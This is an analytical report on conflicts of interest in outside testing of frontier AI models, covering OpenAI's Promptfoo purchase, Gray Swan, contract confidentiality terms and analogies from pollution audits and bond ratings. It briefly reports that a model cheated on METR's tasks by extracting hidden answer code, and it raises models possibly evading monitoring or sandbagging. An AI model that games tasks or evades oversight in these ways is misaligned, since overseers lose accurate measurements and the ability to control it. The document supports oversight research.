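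### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

In March 2026 OpenAI went further than Meta and bought a whole testing company, Promptfoo. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded it in 2024 to make tools for software developers to attack and test their own AI applications. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions. The deal seems to have closed by 16 March, the date of a notice in which Promptfoo says it has joined OpenAI. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub now also describes it as part of OpenAI.

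OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. Two articles cite the data company PitchBook for Promptfoo's value before the sale but give different figures. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million, and Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. OpenAI may have paid much more than either.

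OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue the free open-source version. OpenAI made no promise in its announcement about testing rivals' models, but Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that Promptfoo would continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". Supporting a model may mean only that the tool can connect to it. The founders did not promise to attack OpenAI's models as hard as Anthropic's, or to develop new attacks for both at the same pace.

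Promptfoo remains under the MIT licence, which gives users some protection because anyone can read, copy and change the code. A customer who suspects that the tool tests OpenAI's models too leniently can check the attacks, and a group of unhappy customers could start their own version. Keeping that version up to date would be a lot of work, though; Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it.

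Promptfoo also differed from Gray Swan and Irregular in that its users ran the tests themselves. Those users were largely companies building products on top of AI models, including teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. OpenAI's purchase therefore left the market for outside testing of frontier models about as large as before. But a bank that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival now relies on a tool owned by one of the sellers. Whether the tool now rates OpenAI's models more favorably is unknown, but anyone could check by running versions of the open-source code from before and after the sale on the same models.

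### Zico Kolter's two roles

Gray Swan's closest tie to a developer is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded the firm and is its chief scientist. He also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, or delay the release until OpenAI adds safeguards.

O'Brien (2025) explains in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* how Kolter's post as the panel's chair became more important when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and can attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board as an observer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI, and California's names only him and the state's attorney general. He was still chair in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, as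 the nonprofit is now called.

Kolter's two roles overlap when Gray Swan tests an OpenAI model and the committee then considers whether OpenAI can release it. He would be weighing evidence from a firm he helped found, and he might trust it too much. OpenAI's staff might hesitate to drop a supplier whose co-founder can delay their next product. Kolter presumably owns shares in Gray Swan, so he would also gain if it kept a large client. This is all inference from his two roles, and no public evidence shows that any of it has happened.

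OpenAI disclosed Kolter's position at Gray Swan, then listed as chief technical adviser, in the biography it published when it appointed him to its board in 2024. It is less clear whether he recuses himself when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results. O'Brien's profile mentions neither Gray Swan nor recusal. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who advises the US government's testing centre, CAISI, joined the board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that Christiano, in his role as a government adviser, would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement included no similar note about Kolter.

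There may still be a rule, either in an OpenAI conflict-of-interest policy that covers Kolter or in the agreements with the attorneys general. Christiano's recusal also works in the other direction, since it keeps someone with a seat at OpenAI away from the government's tests. The equivalent for Kolter would be a promise from Gray Swan that he takes no part in its tests of OpenAI or OpenAI's competitors.

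Those competitors might have more reason to complain than OpenAI does. Anthropic and Meta both use Gray Swan, whose chief scientist helps govern OpenAI, one of their main rivals. They have evidently accepted this, although several developers left Scale over a similar worry. Perhaps they trust Gray Swan to keep its clients' secrets, or perhaps they have no good alternative.

Wing Venture Capital, one of Gray Swan's investors, treats the overlap as a selling point. Its *Investing in Gray Swan* praises a chief scientist "embedded at the center of frontier AI governance" and claims that no competitor could hire someone to match this. A better argument for the arrangement is that few people understand attacks on AI models well enough to chair such a committee, and many of those who do work in the industry. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, told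 O'Brien that Kolter seemed like a good choice.

Gray Swan's published results don't appear to favour OpenAI. Anthropic's models came first in both of the firm's large contests in 2025. But these results are weak evidence against favouritism, because so many outsiders can see what happens in a public contest. The committee's deliberations are confidential, and Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever delayed a release.

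### Selling tests and defences together

A firm that sells both tests and remedies has a reason to find faults. Gray Swan sells a filter called Cygnal, and ordinary companies have more reason to buy it if models look easy to break in Gray Swan's tests. Link promotes the company's products by claiming that every AI deployment is "an open attack surface until proven otherwise". Snowflake, a data company whose investment arm put money into Gray Swan, builds Cygnal into its own platform, so at least one investor also has a direct commercial interest in the filter.

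This pressure runs against the usual worry about a paid tester, that it will go easy on its client. The two may not cancel out, because they may affect different results. A firm could write a lenient private report for a developer whose business it wants to keep, and publish alarming figures for the bank security teams that might buy its filter.

Gray Swan would find it hard to invent a fault, because its clients receive transcripts and can repeat the attack. It could much more easily choose the most alarming of several accurate figures. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that one model can have several very different failure rates, and a company that sells a filter has a reason to lead with the highest.

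Gray Swan responds that attack data improves the defence. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a filter trained only on last year's attacks will miss some of this year's. The Arena keeps supplying new attacks for training Cygnal. Wing Venture Capital adds that algorithms generalise from known patterns, while human attackers find unexpected ones.

This is a good argument that the filter will improve, but it doesn't show that the test results are fair. The arrangement also makes the filter harder to evaluate. If Gray Swan tested Cygnal on attacks from the Arena, Cygnal might do well because it had trained on those attacks or close variants of them. A buyer would need a test that used attacks from elsewhere.

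Scale similarly offers both training data and model testing. In April 2025 it released a testing platform that identifies a model's weaknesses and flags where more training data would help, according to the *Scale AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, which copies Wikipedia's article. None of this is evidence that either firm has exaggerated a fault. To show that, an independent tester would have to rerun the tests under the same conditions and get clearly lower failure rates.

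### Larger contracts and the lesson of Enron

A testing firm that also sells a developer other products has more to lose from a harsh report, even if those products have nothing to do with its tests. For example, a firm might earn $1 million from a developer for testing and $50 million for training data. (These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret.) If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the data contract by two percentage points, the expected cost to the firm is $1 million, as much as it earns from testing. A firm that sold only the test would have at most $1 million at risk.

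Scale is the clearest example among the testing firms, because its data business sells to the same companies whose models it ranks. The departures after the Meta deal show that such customers can leave quickly, although they left because of Scale's ownership and not because of a bad score. Scale depends on them less because it has other work, including two Pentagon contracts awarded in 2025 and worth nearly $200 million in total. Some of its new business also creates ties, since Scale lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among its partners on projects in the Gulf. To find out whether these relationships affect its rankings, a researcher would need to know who was buying Scale's data at the time of each test, and Scale doesn't publish that.

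Accountants have faced the same problem. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, many people suspected that those fees had made the auditors lenient. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of companies listed in the United States from selling those companies some other services, including bookkeeping, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. Auditors may still do other work for a client, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

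Listed companies also have to publish what they pay their auditors. Meta (2025) disclosed that in 2024 it paid Ernst & Young $21.4 million for its audit, $7.2 million for audit-related work and $7.7 million for tax services. Meta's shareholders can therefore judge whether the auditor has too much other business with the company at stake. Readers of a Scale leaderboard have only an anonymous source's account of what Meta pays Scale, and no breakdown of what the other developers pay.

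A similar rule for AI testing could stop Gray Swan from selling Cygnal to developers whose models it tests, and stop Scale from selling training data to developers it ranks. American rules on auditors' independence also bar an audit firm's partners from sitting on a client's board, which would rule out an arrangement like Kolter's.

The comparison with auditing has limits. Companies must have their accounts audited, so audit firms can give up consulting for a client and still have a steady business. AI testers have no such guaranteed demand, and a firm that gave up its other products might rely more heavily on test fees from a handful of developers. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors are also still paid by the companies they audit, even when they do no consulting.

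## From contract to published report: who decides what the public sees

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks and pays a firm to find out whether people can get the model to help with cyberattacks. The developer chooses the firm, agrees with it on the question, supplies the model and sets the deadline. The developer also receives the results and decides what to put in the system card, and the firm may need its approval to publish anything. Even if nobody lies, the public may never hear of a serious flaw the firm found.

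### Before the testing starts

A developer has good reason to hire a firm it already knows, because it must trust the firm with an unreleased model. But the choice of firm affects what the test finds. Specialists in hidden instructions may not discover that a patient user can talk the model into writing malware. Developers also have little besides reputation to judge a firm by. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards* (2025). Several said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their earlier work.

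Anthropic has given up part of this choice for reviews of its risk reports, in which it sets out its own view of how dangerous its models are. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic did not extend this change to firms that it pays to attack a model.

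The next decision is what the firm will test. A contract that covers only single attack attempts costs less than one that covers a week of attacks. It is also more likely to produce a reassuring result, even if the firm reports it accurately, because attackers are more likely to succeed the more they try.

Outsiders have more say in some kinds of testing than in others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an open-ended question. In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's methods and evidence. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer surveys, and OpenAI uses their answers in its own assessment.

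OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and it argued that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the work. Over several weeks, the reviewers saw test records and recommended changes. OpenAI decided which recommendations to accept, but it published the ones it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could see where the reviewers and the company had disagreed.

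The developer also decides which version of the model the firm can test. By default OpenAI provides a version that is ready for release, or close to it, and it gives deeper access when it thinks the test requires it. For GPT-5, the outside testers of cyber and biological risks had versions both with and without safeguards. Some other testers could read the model's raw reasoning, which can show whether it is deliberately underperforming. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said the increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Google DeepMind gave outside groups much less access in early 2024. It provided only versions of Gemini with safety training and did not let the groups retrain the model, according to the May 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

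A firm that sees only the safeguarded version can report how well the safeguards held, but not how dangerous the model would be in the hands of someone who got past them. If a firm finds a flaw in an early version and the developer then trains the model further, the developer can truthfully say that the firm tested a different model from the one on sale, and only another test would show whether the flaw remains.

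Evaluators cannot answer some questions with access to a model alone. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and in a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR still could not tell whether successive models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

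If the lawyers take three weeks over the contract and the launch date doesn't move, the firm has less time for testing. Some of the experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a tension between the time testing needs and the commercial pressure to release quickly. One said that in a chaotic situation it is hard even to measure how much time and other resources an evaluation used. A firm that is short of time may not find the worst flaw until after launch, when it can still tell the client but the system card has already been published without it.

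### From results to publication

The client normally sees far more of the results than the public does, and even an honest summary involves choices. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It published all three figures and said none was robust. A developer could quote just one of them in a system card, omitting the other two, and still be reporting a real result.

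The developer writes the system card, so it decides whether to mention an outside test and how much detail to give. Even the more thorough developers disclose different things. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Each contained useful details about chemical and biological tests that the other two left out.

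The firm may also want to publish its own report, with more detail than the developer's summary. Irregular and METR did so for GPT-5, and Apollo Research did so for o1, in each case after OpenAI had reviewed the text. A slow review can greatly reduce a report's effect, because customers may have adopted the model and journalists may have moved on to the next one before the report appears.

A developer reviewing a report can also remove the evidence and leave the conclusion. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor draws a public conclusion from facts that it keeps private. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism, because the practice lets a developer share secrets with an assessor without sharing them with competitors. But readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement. If the firm writes that the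 safeguards are weak and the developer removes every example, the statement is still true but will persuade fewer people.

### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's 2025 post is unusually informative because it includes three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The tester is called a "Supplier" in two excerpts and a "Researcher" in the third, so the excerpts probably come from at least two agreements. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and a particular firm's contract may differ.

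OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, model credits, or both. Some decline it because of their organisation's philosophy. OpenAI doesn't say which ones, or whether those that refused money still took credits. METR's free tokens would probably count as compensation under OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results, so a firm earns as much for a report full of failures as for a clean one. That rules out the most direct way of buying a good result, but OpenAI makes no promise about who will get the next contract.

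OpenAI's supplier terms define confidential information very broadly. It includes information about OpenAI's technology, finances and customers, as well as the supplier's own "work product" and the terms of the agreement. If a firm finds that it can get past the safeguards in 40 out of 50 attempts, that result is OpenAI's confidential information, even if OpenAI learned of it only from the firm. The firm must keep the result secret and may use it only to do its work for OpenAI.

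A separate clause lets the supplier use its work non-commercially for research, teaching and academic publication. The supplier must not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent. OpenAI must also review and approve the text in writing before the supplier publishes it or shows it to anyone else. In some cases OpenAI seems to own the work outright, because the clause provides for OpenAI to license it back to the supplier.

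OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. The excerpts also contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no way for the supplier to appeal. On the published wording alone, OpenAI could refuse a report because it disliked the conclusion, or never reply. The full contracts may deal with these points.

METR provides the best evidence of how OpenAI uses this power, and it is fairly reassuring. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they had for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR cut from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist on which OpenAI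 had given assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

METR's experience may not be typical of paid firms, though. It takes no fee from OpenAI and has a public reputation, so it risks less in a dispute with OpenAI than a firm with a handful of customers would. METR's notes also come from reviews that ended in publication. If OpenAI had blocked another evaluator's report, there would probably be no public note about it.

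The ban on commercial use matters more to a firm than to a nonprofit. It presumably allows conference papers but not sales brochures. Many firms publish technical reports partly to attract customers, and it is unclear from the excerpts how OpenAI would treat those reports. Under terms like these, Gray Swan would need separate permission to train its products on attacks from a private OpenAI test, as it does with attacks from the Arena. One public benefit of the ban is that it makes it harder for a firm to use an alarming result to advertise its own filter.

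Under the third excerpt, from the researcher terms, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this industry. A researcher who tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 might have to wait until the summer of 2027 to share what they learned, and METR was already publishing results on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The limit is therefore more useful to historians than to customers choosing a model. Neither of the supplier excerpts includes it, so it may not apply to paid firms.

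### What an evaluator could publish if OpenAI refused

The two sets of terms differ on who decides what the public sees. The table is based on a plain reading of the excerpts, and other parts of the contracts could change that reading.

| Material | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Results from a version that OpenAI hasn't released | No | After two years, unless they are a trade secret |
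| Results from the released version | No | Yes, in non-commercial research |
| Facts that have lawfully become public | Yes | Yes |
| Test methods the evaluator already had | Yes | Yes |
| The terms of the contract | No | Unclear |

The second row is the least certain for suppliers. A supplier needs written approval to publish even after the model's launch. One excerpt might suggest otherwise, because it treats a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released the model by the proposed publication date, but the other makes all the supplier's work product confidential whether or not the model is public. If OpenAI summarises the finding in its system card, the supplier can presumably repeat that summary.

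OpenAI applies confidentiality to each version of a model separately, which affects some of the most important results. Testers need a version that answers harmful requests to learn what a model could do if misused. OpenAI never releases that version to the public, so results from it remain confidential even after the ordinary version goes on sale. A researcher would have to wait at least two years to publish them, and a supplier might never be able to.

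A supplier whose report is blocked might not even be able to explain its silence, because its contract terms are confidential and a refusal to allow publication would probably count as information about OpenAI's business. The supplier could test the released model again from an ordinary account, as METR did with two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it would start after launch and without the raw reasoning or the version that answers everything. It may also use confidential information only in its work for OpenAI, so it would have to avoid using what it learned in the paid test, which would be awkward if it already knew which attack worked.

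The researcher terms allow disclosure under a law or court order, if the researcher tries to limit it and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A regulator with legal powers could therefore obtain findings the researcher wasn't free to publish. The supplier excerpts contain no such exception, but OpenAI may have left it out of the post.

The terms METR describes for its own work are closer to the researcher terms. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about the risk of GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, while METR could publish anything based only on public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had even less freedom in its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. METR later explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside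 the companies what it found.

### The case for review

Developers have serious reasons to read a report before it is published. A tester may know that a model exists, what it can do and when it will launch, which a competitor would like to know. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

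If a firm finds a prompt that gets a released model to help with a biological weapon, publishing the prompt before the developer has blocked it would help the people the test was meant to stop. A report can also give away trade secrets by accident, for example in a long extract from a model's reasoning. Outside testers may also run the model with the wrong settings or mistake a fault in their own software for a fault in the model, and the developer's engineers are well placed to notice such errors.

 

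If developers had no control over their secrets, they would show testers less, and the tests would be shallower. METR accepts this argument and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material.

These reasons support giving developers control over particular facts more than control over conclusions. A developer could protect itself fairly well with the right to remove secrets and dangerous details within a fixed period, and it could respond to any errors in public. But a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. For example, competitors would learn a lot from a report that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. This objection is much weaker once the model is on sale.

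### Terms at Anthropic, Google and Meta

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to be assessed by METR without a general right to approve its public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments.

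The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could leave the project silently and for any reason, including dislike of its private report. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

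Anthropic has also let METR criticise its risk reports in public. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions, for instance to protect its training methods and the names of organisations it works with. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from readers. Anthropic released its report alongside the review, although its own team did not endorse every concern the reviewers raised.

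The practice continued in 2026, when METR saw an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) later drew on that material, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In the original version of that second review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on one kind of risk, which shows that an outside reviewer can publish an unwelcome judgement about Anthropic.

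But METR was unpaid, and it was reviewing documents that Anthropic had already decided to publish. None of these sources gives the terms on which Anthropic, Google or Meta hires commercial firms to test models, so their paid testers might have more or less freedom than OpenAI's suppliers.

### Choosing among several reports

A developer that chooses which reports to publish can mislead the public even if every report is accurate. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and the developer commissions three independent tests, each with a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that all three miss it is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so if the developer has to publish every report, the public has an 87.5% chance of learning about the flaw.

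Now suppose the developer may publish one report of its choice. It has a clean report unless all three tests find the flaw, which also happens 12.5% of the time. So 87.5% of the time it can publish an honest report by a competent firm that found nothing wrong.

The two figures match only because each test has an even chance of success. Better tests make it harder to find a clean report:

| Chance that each test finds the flaw | Public learns of it if all three reports appear | Developer has a clean report to show |
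|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 27.1% |

A clean report is much weaker evidence to a reader who doesn't know how many tests took place. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a flaw, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the flaw if it exists and never raises a false alarm. One clean report from a single test should lower the reader's estimate to 33%, and three clean reports from three tests should lower it to 11%. One clean report that the developer picked from three should lower it only to 47%.

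Testers borrow one another's methods and tend to miss the same things, so real tests are not independent. This makes publishing all the reports less informative, but it also gives the developer less to choose from. A developer can publish selectively without bad intentions. Its staff will naturally look harder for mistakes in a report that found a serious flaw, and they may sincerely decide that the clean report was better work. They may also have fixed the flaw before launch and see no point in publishing a report on an earlier version of the model.

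No public record shows that a developer has picked among reports in this way, but OpenAI's supplier terms would allow it. Readers could assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Shlegeris points out that this gives developers a reason to disclose but also makes the assessor easier to discredit. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. Readers also can't hold silence against a developer unless they know that a test took place.

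### What published reports disclose

Staufer and colleagues examined how much 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 disclosed about the circumstances of the testing. Thirteen came from developers and seven from outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. None came from Gray Swan, Irregular, Haize Labs or Scale AI. The researchers scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how fully it covered each of nine topics, but did not judge the quality of the tests.

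Reports scored highest on the limitations of the tests, averaging 1.30 points out of 2, and on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25. They also scored fairly well on how the evaluators ran the tests. They scored lower on who the evaluators were, averaging 0.75. Twelve of the 20 reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, which readers would need to know to check for bias.

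Only seven reports described the evaluators' level of access to the model, computing power, time or other resources, and none did so fully. The average was 0.35. Readers of the other 13 could not tell whether the testers had failed to break the model because it was robust or because they had too little time.

The lowest average score, 0.15, was for the integrity of the process, which covers how the developer selected the evaluators, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Three of the 20 reports scored one point each, and the other 17 scored zero, including all seven from outside organisations. The three that scored were developers' reports, and their disclosures were mostly about people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not about the evaluators. Readers couldn't tell from the outside organisations' reports whether those organisations had conflicts of interest.

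The average score for review was 1.10, which overstates the amount of independent checking because the category also includes summaries for non-specialists and clear definitions. Only four reports stated whether they had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication, and five gave the public a way to send corrections. The survey did not score whether the developer had a right to approve the text.

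METR has since begun to supply some of the missing information. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR had, and a note at the top explains OpenAI's right of approval. A paid firm could add a similar note about who chose the question, how long the test lasted and what the client removed. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, the firm would need OpenAI's permission to publish the note.

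## Why payment could change a finding, and what other industries show

Finding a serious flaw helps a firm win more fault-finding work but may lose it the next assurance contract. A developer that hires a firm to find faults wants to hear about them privately, because its engineers can block any attack they learn about before launch. It may not rehire a firm that finds nothing. A developer that hires a firm for assurance wants a favorable result that it can show to customers, regulators or insurers.

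Many AI contracts serve both purposes, as Gray Swan's private red-teaming does. Suppose the firm running such a test finds twelve ways around a model's safeguards and reports them all to the developer, whose engineers block nine. The developer truthfully states in the system card that an outside firm tested the model and that it acted on the findings, but readers don't know that three of the attacks still work. When a developer praises its testers for being tough, it may well be right about the private report, but outsiders learn little from that praise about the public one.

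### When softening a report pays

A firm that cared only about money would gain by softening a report if

(chance of losing the client × value of future fees) > (chance of being found out × cost to its reputation)

The chance of losing the client means the extra chance that an honest report creates. Suppose a firm expects $6 million in future fees from a developer, and a harsh public report would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing them. Honesty then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $6 million, or $1.8 million. Suppose also that a softened report has a 10% chance of coming to light, which would cost the firm $10 million in lost business. Softening has an expected cost of only $1 million, so the firm comes out $800,000 ahead by doing it. If the chance of discovery rises to 25%, the expected cost of softening rises to $2.5 million and honesty pays better. The two sides are equal when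 the chance of discovery is 18%. (All these figures are invented.)

A firm can soften a report without lying. It can lead with the lower of two accurate failure rates, call a failure "moderate" when it could have called it "serious", or stop looking for failures once it has enough for a respectable report. Outsiders are much less likely to catch any of this than an invented result, so if payment affects AI testing, it is more likely to do so through these choices than through fraud.

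OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to the results barely changes either side of the inequality. The left side counts future fees, including those for any other products. The right side includes the chance of discovery, which confidentiality keeps low.

The inequality leaves out professional pride and honesty, and nobody outside the industry knows the real figures for any AI testing firm. But researchers have measured what happens in other industries when evaluators are paid by those they evaluate.

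### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures emissions from the pipes and chimneys. Traditionally, the factory has chosen and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement.

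The old system had strict rules for auditors. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

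The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

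The colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system for comparison. Under that system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory complying with the pollution standard. The new system cut that by 80%, to around 6%.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the trial by the same researchers, shows how the false readings clustered. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for soot and dust from chimneys fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit presumably attracted less suspicion than a much lower one.

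Average pollution from factories under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre that supported the trial. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the difference persisted when they compared audits by the same firm, so the new system had changed how existing auditors behaved and not simply brought in more honest ones. In Gujarat, at least, auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, even though the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, whom the researchers cite, have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply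 involved in a client's interests.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial doesn't show the effect of payment alone. They think the changes depend on one another. If factories could choose their auditors, an auditor facing back-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors earned a higher fee but faced no back-checks, a factory could still pay them on the side for a good report. An auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, but it doesn't come from the randomised comparison.

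In the trial, factories could no longer drop their auditors, and auditors who misreported were more likely to get caught. Auditors also earned considerably more per audit than before. The trial is therefore evidence against letting the client choose and pay the tester, but not against paying testers well.

### Standard & Poor's after 1974

Bond rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. For a long time investors paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings*, used this period to test whether charging issuers affected S&P's ratings.

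"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. In 1974, S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward, they rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A stronger economy or safer borrowers should have raised Moody's ratings too, so neither would explain why the gap closed.

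The rise averaged about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it reduced the interest rate on a typical bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for weaker borrowers with more need of a good rating, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

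*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation. A contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to information that isn't public, which might rightly lead it to rate some bonds higher. Consistent with this, after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with those of agencies that investors paid. Companies that received higher ratings from the issuer-paid agencies also tended to make larger profits later.

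Both explanations may be partly right. Inside information probably matters most for weak borrowers, so the rise in their ratings fits either one. Better information less easily explains why ratings rose mainly where the fees were high.

Other research suggests that the size of the fee matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

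The same trade-off exists in AI testing. A developer is more likely to share an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, with a firm it has under contract. A paid test could therefore be more accurate than an unpaid one and still slightly favour the client. But access doesn't have to depend on payment, since METR gets considerable access without being paid.

### Drug and device studies

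Companies that make drugs and medical devices often run or fund the studies that test their products. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined evidence from 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways.

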